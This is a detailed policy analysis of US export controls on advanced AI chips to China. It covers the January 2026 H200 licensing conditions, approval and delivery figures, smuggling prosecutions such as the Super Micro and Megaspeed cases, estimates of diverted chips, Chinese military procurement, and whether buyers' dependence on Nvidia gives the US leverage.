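The totals in the first row come from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*, and the rest come from Kessler. He told Congress that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Kessler had an incentive to say this because he was seeking funding, but GAO, Congress's auditing office, also found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs, although its funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

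Congress set aside at least $10 million in the 2026 budget to enforce end-use and end-user restrictions on advanced chips and related technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). More officers would help most in countries that let them in freely, such as those where smugglers relabel shipments. In China, the number of visits also depends on how many the Ministry of Commerce arranges.

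### The January 2026 rule, condition by condition

Under the January 2026 rule, exporters of H200-class chips must provide a long list of assurances to qualify for case-by-case review. Officials can check some of these while the chips are still in the United States, but others concern what the buyer does later.

| Condition | Before shipment, officials can check | Only after delivery can they check |
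|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second | The chip's measured performance | – |
| Sales to China capped at 50% of US sales | The exporter's sales records | – |
| No delay to American customers | Order books and production plans | Whether delays occurred |
| Test by an American laboratory | The laboratory and its certificate | – |
| No military end use or end user | The names and owners of declared parties | Actual uses and users |
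| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks by the buyer | The written procedure | Whether the buyer follows it |
| List of remote users | The names on the list | Who really uses the chips |
| Limits on sharing trained models | The buyer's undertaking | Where the models go |
| Physical security | The exporter's description | Whether the chips stay in place |

The performance limits are the easiest to enforce. The H200 is well within both limits, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, is only just under the TPP limit. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell an improved chip under an old name.

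An independent laboratory tests a sample from every shipment and certifies that the chips are no faster than the application claims, but the test does not show whether they will be put to military use. According to the Federal Register, the laboratory chooses the sample itself, must have its headquarters in the United States and may have no financial stake in the deal. The testing must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. According to Tang and Tran, the purpose of this detour is to let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

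The 50 per cent cap compares computing power sold in the two markets:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to customers in the United States

The cap is based on a comparison of Chinese and American totals for the same product, from its launch to the date of the application. Because every H200 has the same TPP, China can receive one chip for every two sold in the United States. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank critical of the sales, estimated that this would allow about 890,000 chips, counting the H200 and MI325X together. The cap limits China's total but not the number any one buyer can receive. It also counts all past American sales, even if the customer has since replaced the chips.

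The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers. Order books show fairly well whether orders would be delayed, but the effect on capacity is harder to judge because it depends on what a Taiwanese factory would otherwise have produced.

The assurance about military use covers more than armed forces. Under the EAR, a "military end user" can also be a national police or intelligence service, or any organisation whose work is intended to support military end uses. Officials can screen the declared buyer, its owners and its known contracts. But a civilian company would pass this screening even if it took on its first defence project a year later or secretly lent servers to a military institute.

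Rented access has its own conditions. A Chinese cloud company must describe how it will keep prohibited users out, and the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The list helps identify a known military university before the sale. But cloud companies gain and lose customers every day, and the exporter cannot independently see who logs in.

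A further condition requires a buyer that rents out computing to commit not to pass weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give a military user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These limits are meant to block the easiest military route, in which an army adapts a model that a civilian company has trained. The rule leaves open whether publishing the weights online counts as passing them on, and a file of weights carries no reliable mark of the chips that produced it.

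BIS promises in the rule to confirm the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not require buyers to accept inspections or submit regular inventories. By contrast, Avellar and Grunewald note that data centres in BIS's Validated End User programme, which gives pre-approved buyers easier access to chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS can write similar duties into an individual licence, and Nvidia describes its approvals as "subject to strict conditions", so some buyers may have accepted more than the published rule requires.

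The certifications have legal value even where nobody can check them. Making a false statement to BIS is an offence, and a written promise is easier to prove in court than a buyer's unspoken intention. To certify, an exporter must also ask questions that it might prefer to avoid. But if the buyer deceives the exporter, the exporter has certified in good faith, and the buyer is hard to prosecute because they are in China.

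The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called verifying end users and end uses "nearly impossible" once chips are in China. Tang and Tran were slightly more cautious, judging the conditions difficult to audit and enforce there. They pointed to shell companies, redirected chips and military-civil fusion (China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces). Officials can settle some assurances before shipment, but these mostly protect American customers and limit the speed and number of the chips. The assurances about military use are largely promises by a buyer in a country where BIS cannot make unannounced visits.

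### How many chips BIS approved and how many arrived

Licensing figures usually stay secret, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to export 3.4 million chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000. It also alleges that Nvidia asked to use intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling.

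The US approved the sales between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total.

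Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. The department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants. The approvals do not necessarily break that rule, because the Pentagon's list and the EAR's definition of a military end user are separate legal tests. But the Commerce Department was licensing chips for companies that the Pentagon regards as tied to the Chinese military.

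The total is also very close to the estimated cap of 890,000. If that estimate is right, within six months BIS approved nearly all the chips the cap allowed, although the published total may include chips other than the H200 and MI325X. The cap would then have limited approvals more than any judgement about individual buyers did.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS had approved. Reuters reported in May that the United States had cleared about ten companies to buy H200s but that none had received any. In July, AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quoted Kessler telling Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Deccan Chronicle. Tencent had received one-fifteenth of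 the chips BIS had approved for it.

Sales then picked up before they stopped. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in its latest quarter and was no longer shipping any. Nobody has published a count of the chips. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000, about a tenth of the number approved. That would be enough for several clusters of the size used to train a large language model.

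Beijing caused much of the gap. Chinese customs halted H200 deliveries in January, Mayer Brown noted, and officials reportedly told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. Tang and Tran described reports that Beijing tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, added that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. This creates a difficulty under American rules, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to chips for Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but American rules treat it as part of China.

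The American conditions on the chips that did arrive now depend on the checks and promises described above. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping does not affect those chips.

### How the United States monitors exported weapons

American law treats exported weapons more strictly after delivery than it treats exported AI chips. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks on arms that companies sell abroad directly, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme checks on arms that the US government sells or gives away. A government that receives such arms agrees in the contract to let American officials verify their use and not to pass them on without American consent.

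Embassy staff inspect the storerooms for the most sensitive items, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision equipment, and count the stock by serial number, usually every year. The buyer must report losses and account for the missiles it fires. The January rule requires no equivalent routine for exported H200s, even though BIS justifies controlling them on military grounds.

Arms monitoring also has gaps. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general found that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely tracked equipment that Ukraine had received. The war made counting difficult, but Ukraine wanted more weapons and so had a strong reason to cooperate.

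The inspection system for exported missiles would work less well for chips in China, for two reasons. An ally that buys missiles has usually accepted inspections as part of a long military relationship, while China regards American inspectors in its data centres as a security risk. A missile can also be used only once, so an annual count would reveal a missing or fired one. A chip can train a military model without leaving its rack, and the model can be taken out of the building as a file, so the count would detect a stolen chip but not this use.

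### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced a bill in December 2025 that would apply part of the arms-sale process to AI chips. Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act* identifies it as H.R. 6875. Mast argued that if Congress oversees missile sales to other countries, it should oversee chip sales too. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

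The bill would write into law the requirement for a licence to export advanced chips, reexport them or transfer them within a country. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress and wait 30 days before issuing a licence for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela or Macau. Mayer Brown compared this notice to the one Congress receives for large arms sales.

Reports differ on which chips the bill covers. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described a draft that covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* described performance limits under which sales of the H20 to buyers not on a blacklist would not need a licence. Either version would cover the H200.

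Congress can currently demand licensing information but has no fixed period in which to act on it. According to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*, from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, the Commerce Department must provide this information, including licence applications, if the chairman or senior opposition member of the relevant committee asks for it. Mast's release in November came about six months after the last approvals it covered. Under his bill, lawmakers would learn of the Tencent and Alibaba licences while they could still object.

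During the 30 days, Congress could pass a joint resolution to block a licence. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. Advance notice can still have an effect, because officials sometimes change or delay an arms sale when senior lawmakers object in private.

The bill adopts the part of arms control that comes before the sale. The provisions Mayer Brown describes include no yearly inventories or storeroom inspections, and Congress would have to judge each sale on the same promises about military use that the exporter gives BIS.

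## What records show about diverted chips and military buyers

American court filings, customs data and Chinese purchasing notices show that restricted AI chips have entered China without licences, probably in very large numbers, and that Chinese military units have tried to buy them. It is much harder to show that the diverted chips reached those units, because investigators usually lose track of a chip when it crosses into China, and a purchasing notice records what a unit wanted, which may differ from what it received.

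### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw as a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as an outside broker. The Associated Press identified the server maker, which prosecutors did not name, as Super Micro, a Californian company.

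Prosecutors allege that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, as if for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a shipping firm repacked them for China. Over about three weeks in April and May 2025, at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China without a licence. At an assumed $300,000 to $400,000 each, that would be 1,300 to 1,700 servers, or 10,000 to 14,000 chips, enough to train a large general language model in a few weeks. An FBI official spoke of only "hundreds of servers", so there may have been fewer servers at a higher price.

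Super Micro's first safeguard was to ask who the end user was. According to the indictment, the defendants and the buyer's executives answered with false documents, and two of the defendants worked for Super Micro, whose compliance staff had to judge the answer. Super Micro audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly left. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines.

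The Commerce Department then arranged its own post-shipment verification, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Prosecutors allege that security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies for it. Both visits relied on a physical count, which works only if the inspector can tell a working server from a copy, usually by seeing it run.

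The servers' electricity needs would have been a better clue. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that the buyer was OBON, a Bangkok firm. Its $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who had asked OBON where it would power them could have noticed the problem without inspecting the shipment.

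Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a digest of official statements and Associated Press reporting. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro said it was cooperating with the government and that the defendants had violated its policies. In CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, Nvidia said it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective".

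### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal. According to press reports that Grunewald collected, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced the company to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

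American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published the number it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

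If Nvidia's later statement is right, Megaspeed may have had tens of thousands of expensive chips in storage. That would be odd for a rental business, though a shortage of data-centre space could explain it. If the statement is wrong, Nvidia could not establish where more than a third of the chips were. Either way, a count in late 2025 cannot show where the chips had been earlier.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang, in an indictment that replaced an earlier one. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed the purchase of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated the servers' shipment to China and used his companies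 to hide who the buyers were.

The indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to chip smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company found diversion hard to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

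Inquisitr reports that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list that June. Prosecutors allege that Liaw still kept helping Shao buy servers for Megaspeed, and that one request, for more than 1,000 servers, went through another company. A hold on a named customer stops only orders in that customer's name. If the allegation is true, this hold failed because a senior executive knew who the real buyer was and the compliance department did not.

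The December charges also alleged links to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The US attorney said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, and prosecutors described one as a conglomerate with such ties. But "ties" can range from a shared investor to a weapons contract. The charges concern the export of the servers, so prosecutors do not have to prove what anyone trained on them. Shao is a fugitive believed to be in China.

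### Cases in Taiwan and Thailand

In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, which is much more powerful than the H200. The defendants allegedly said the servers were for a rented facility in Taiwan. According to the Institute for the Study of War, prosecutors found that this facility lacked the rack space, power and bandwidth to use them, and they allege that the Nvidia manager falsely assured colleagues that on-site inspections had cleared it. Taiwanese customs intercepted 56 of the servers, but the other 74 reached Chinese customers.

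Screening by the seller can also stop a deal. In a second American case in March 2026, prosecutors charged two US citizens and a Hong Kong national with conspiring to send Nvidia servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it. Such refusals are hard to count because they seldom lead to prosecution.

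In most of the cases Grunewald reviewed, a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than it had a clear business use for. BIS's guidance lists such orders as a red flag, but the companies still received the chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Court cases cover only the smugglers whom investigators caught, so researchers have to estimate the total from documents and trade data. Their results range from a few dozen chips to more than a million, mostly because they count different things.

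C4ADS counted only chips named in the records it searched. In Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is less than the price of a typical new AI server.

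The servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in three weeks were worth 38 times as much as those 50 shipments. C4ADS acknowledges that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. Smugglers have good reason to leave the names of restricted chips off customs forms, and private Chinese companies, unlike public bodies, do not have to publish their contracts.

Trade statistics can reveal mislabelled shipments because each shipment should appear twice, as one country's export and another's import. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for the research group Epoch AI, compares the two records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, since a smuggler has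 to deceive the officials who enforce export rules but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs. However, customs totals do not show which servers held AI chips, and two countries' figures seldom match perfectly even for honest trade.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, estimates a far larger total. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives this as up to 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. An H200 alone draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the rest of the server and the cooling adds to that, so the real number of chips is probably lower.

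Factories ship more AI chips than data centres outside China report having, so Nanos and colleagues looked for the missing chips in customs data. The servers China records as coming from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan records sending to China. Part of the gap exists because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server travels through Malaysia, China counts it as coming from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as going to Malaysia.

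The gap also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence, so Nanos and colleagues used prices to tell them apart from AI servers. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, far too much for ordinary machines. Using only public trade statistics, they counted at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026.

That sum would account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server held eight. If each server and its cooling needed 15 kilowatts, they would draw about 400 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the total. The rest must come from earlier years and other routes, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest of those routes is re-export from the United States. They also rely on private sources that outsiders cannot check. Another weakness is that, in their comparison of factories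 and data centres, a chip in a warehouse or an unreported data centre would look missing.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | What it misses or may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, contracts | Restricted chips named in Chinese university and institute contracts over six months | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Misses private buyers and contracts that do not name the chip |
| C4ADS, shipments | Identifiable shipments through three countries, 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Misses goods under false descriptions and other routes |
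| Juniewicz | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | Misses other countries; may include ordinary servers |
| Nanos and colleagues | Supply-chain gap, trade data and private sources | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Misses chips rented abroad; may include chips in storage |

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which draws mainly on indictments and journalism, also excludes them. It is somewhat higher than the estimates from CNAS and ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap. Grunewald counted both smuggled and rented chips and concluded that together they probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

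Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by early November 2026, about half of what Nvidia's reported sales would suggest. This is possibly because Chinese buyers had to keep much of their allowance outside the mainland. If the estimate by Nanos and colleagues is even roughly right, smugglers have brought in many times more chips than licensed exporters.

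### Military-civil fusion

Few of these estimates identify the chips' final users, and China's military-civil fusion can make even a known user hard to classify as civilian or military. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, Xi Jinping told a military delegation in March 2013 that China had to integrate its military and civilian sectors more closely, and this became a national strategy two years later.

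The "Seven Sons" universities are hard to classify as either civilian or military buyers. The ministry that helps fund them and appoint their staff also oversees a department that promotes military-civil fusion. In 2019, 26 per cent of the employed graduates of Northwestern Polytechnical University worked for Chinese defence contractors, as did 13 per cent of those from Nanjing University of Science and Technology. Most of these graduates worked elsewhere, but too many joined the defence industry for an exporter to treat the universities as ordinary customers.

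A graduate of Beihang University, another of the seven, told the magazine that defence was a small part of the university's work and compared it to Pentagon-funded research at American universities. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, answered this sort of comparison by saying that the Communist Party has a unique degree of control over China's universities. The disagreement matters less for training chips than it might seem, because even if 95 per cent of a university's work is civilian, a few servers in one laboratory are enough to train a target recogniser.

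In 2022, CSET, the Georgetown research centre where Bresnick works, warned that a policy aimed only at sales to China's armed forces and large state defence companies could leave the country's military AI industry largely untouched, because the armed forces often buy finished systems from private firms and universities.

### What military buyers asked for

Researchers know about the Chinese military's interest in Nvidia chips because the military advertises many of its purchases. A unit publishes a tender that describes what it wants, suppliers bid, and a later notice may name the winner and the price. In a 2022 study, CSET used these records to identify 97 individual AI chips in the military's purchases. American companies, mainly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, had designed nearly all of them. CSET found no contract for a Chinese-designed AI chip.

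Every contract went to a Chinese intermediary. None of the seven suppliers was on either of the two US blacklists CSET checked, and CSET thought it likely that none of the chips had needed an export licence at the time. The study shows what the military bought with little legal obstacle before the October 2022 controls, which makes it a useful baseline for what came later.

*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) covers more than 3,800 procurement records of the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records name a particular AI chip, and 374 companies acted as suppliers or intermediaries. Costello is a former White House cyber official who works for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses.

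Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other chip, and the H100 appears in 58, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China to meet the first American export limits, appear in 70 and 17 records. A record does not necessarily show a violation, because the A100 came under control only in October 2022, and the A800 records date from the year or so when Nvidia could legally sell that chip in China.

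The buyers include the Rocket Force, the Air Force, the Cyberspace Force and the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2015. The university awarded the largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, for a cluster of 474 computers, an average of about $116,000 each. Eight of Nvidia's best data-centre chips would cost more than that, so most of the computers probably had fewer chips, cheaper ones or none.

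The stated purposes vary. In January 2024, a Cyberspace Force unit requested A100-class servers and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program, which is a military use of AI chips that doesn't involve AI. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s with American network-security equipment, and WireScreen thinks the purchase was for a range to practise cyberattacks. The Wire China found a request from Northwestern Polytechnical University for servers to process drone data, but most of the records its reporters reviewed gave no intended use.

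Universities outside the armed forces usually stated civilian aims for the chips they sought. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a state telecommunications institute that awarded a contract for four A100s to use in a communications platform. It also lists Shanghai Maritime University, which put out a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has also supplied an institute owned by a state shipbuilder that makes warships, which justifies further scrutiny but does not make the terminal a military project.

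Costello argued that export controls had raised the cost of buying at every stage. WireScreen found failed tenders, suppliers that ran short, and buyers seeking Nvidia chips inside Chinese-brand servers. Some suppliers were large listed companies, while others were one-person firms that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted customer. Another kind of supplier went from trading food to selling AI chips on the same day.

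The military can also buy computing time instead of chips. Its Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a Chinese computing company, a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 160 chips running for a year. The chips can stay in a civilian data centre inside China, so there is no delivery to a military address that someone could notice.

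### Awards, deliveries and the replies to them

WireScreen said in its announcement that the PLA "has been acquiring" American chips for years. The Wire China, describing the same research, wrote that the PLA had attempted to acquire A100s and A800s hundreds of times. The Wire China's wording fits the evidence better because many of the records show a request or the choice of a supplier, neither of which proves that chips arrived.

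The magazine applied the same caution to its own investigation, published in July 2026. It compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partners with WireScreen's procurement database, so its findings are not fully independent of Costello's. At least 23 of these partners have won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the Entity List or tied to the military. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and a PLA unit.

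The average contract was worth about $250,000, too little to buy one new server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or for chips that matched their specifications, but the records do not show that each deal included them. One partner, Shandong Yiran, told the magazine that its military contracts had involved no Nvidia products. A deal that included Nvidia products could still have been legal, because blacklisted universities can buy some weaker ones made outside the United States.

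Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions about how it vets its partners. A spokesperson said that any company could join the partner network but "that does not mean they receive products from us", and repeated the company's argument about China's domestic chips. WireScreen does not assert that Nvidia or any other American company knew of the transactions in its study. Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that it could not track individual resales of its products. That is consistent with not knowing about the transactions, but it gives little assurance that Nvidia would detect future ones.

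Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that the United States had used national security as a pretext to unfairly blacklist Chinese companies, and that China supported "lawful business cooperation". This statement does not address whether military units bought the chips. China's defence ministry did not respond when Reuters asked about its military uses of AI.

### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

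The clearest sign that the Chinese military adopts civilian models is its interest in DeepSeek's open-weight models. A Reuters review published in the Taipei Times found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, studied several hundred tenders and found that those involving DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025.

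Some projects have gone beyond tenders. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek's models to improve how drone swarms make decisions against small, slow aircraft.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours for the same task. Reuters could not verify this. Even 48 hours would give human planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. Neither the people nor the system could do much planning at these speeds, so the claim is weak evidence of the system's ability, though it does show the researchers' enthusiasm for it.

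A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not respond to questions. Military use of DeepSeek's model, whether in a tender or a vehicle, does not prove that the company helped, because the model's weights are public.

Landship Information Technology, which fits AI systems into military vehicles, said its system for finding targets in satellite images used Huawei chips. A search for Nvidia's name in military tenders would miss Huawei chips, as well as the civilian chips that trained DeepSeek's models.

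### From a tender to a fielded weapon

An imported chip has to pass through several steps before it contributes to a weapon, and the public evidence becomes thinner at each one.

| Step | Best public evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | Hundreds of Chinese procurement records that name a restricted chip | The unit may not find a supplier |
| Award | The defence university's $55 million cluster; bids won by Nvidia partners | The winner may deliver late, deliver something else or fail to deliver |
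| Delivery | The alleged shipments for customers with military ties; patent applications that mention A100s | Charges are unproven, and applications do not show when the chips arrived |
| Training | The Rocket Force university's patent application, which describes training on A100s | It is the applicant's own account |
| Fielded system | Norinco's P60 vehicle with a DeepSeek model | A public unveiling does not prove use by troops |

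The evidence that military buyers issued tenders for chips is strong, because they had no obvious reason to invent demand on their own purchasing sites. The evidence that they awarded contracts is nearly as good, but whether the chips were delivered is much less certain. Smuggling cases show that large numbers of servers probably reached China, and procurement records show that military units wanted such servers, but a particular smuggled server could just as easily have gone to an internet company.

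Patent applications partly fill the gap. The 35 that Reuters found suggest that the controls did not keep A100s away from every military researcher, though the researchers could have rented the chips or bought them before the ban. In the same two years, the defence university and the Seven Sons also filed 15 applications that mention Huawei's AI chips, so some of these institutions had an alternative.

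None of these studies traces a chip from export to a weapon in service. The Rocket Force application comes closest, but it does not show when the chips reached China or whether anyone built the system.

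## Whether dependence on the supplier gives leverage

Chinese military units kept seeking Nvidia chips long after the United States banned their sale, even though Nvidia says it does not support diverted systems. This is relevant to a common argument for exporting AI chips, that a buyer who depends on American technology has to consider American wishes because the supplier could cut it off.

Dependence on the supplier gives leverage only if a cut-off would hurt the buyer quickly. A laboratory can adapt a large language model on one server in a day and a half, and ten thousand H200s can train such a model from scratch in under three weeks. A cut-off that starts to hurt a year later would prevent neither.

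### What a buyer still needs after delivery

An H200 needs a driver, the software that lets a server's operating system control the chip. Developers also use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. Both run on the owner's machines without contacting Nvidia, and the owner can copy them to other servers. Some of Nvidia's paid products, such as the one that divides a chip among several virtual machines, check for a licence, but a developer can train a model without them.

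A buyer who lost access to updates would miss security fixes at once and, after a year or two, support for newer programming tools, but a training run would continue as before. Engineers usually avoid changing the software during a run anyway, because a new version can introduce errors.

Breakdowns are a more serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It blamed 148 of them on faulty chips and another 72 on the chips' memory. Those 220 faults work out to about 9 per cent of the chips per year. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9 per cent is a pessimistic estimate of how many a buyer would lose. If it lost that many every year and repaired none:

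share of chips still working after *t* years = 0.91ᵗ

A cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 7,500 left after three years and 6,200 after five, although old chips may fail faster. An 18-day training run on the cluster would have about 45 faults. Developers plan for these by saving the weights regularly, so they can restart from the last copy on spare servers. Despite such faults, Meta's cluster spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

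A military laboratory with one server has no spares, but it has only eight chips that can fail. At the same rate, the chance of a fault is about 0.3 per cent during a day-and-a-half adaptation and slightly more than 50 per cent over a full year.

Buyers can also get repairs elsewhere. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. Replacements are available on the unofficial market. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reports that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server of eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A military programme that needed two servers could probably afford that, though it would strain an internet company that needed a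 thousand.

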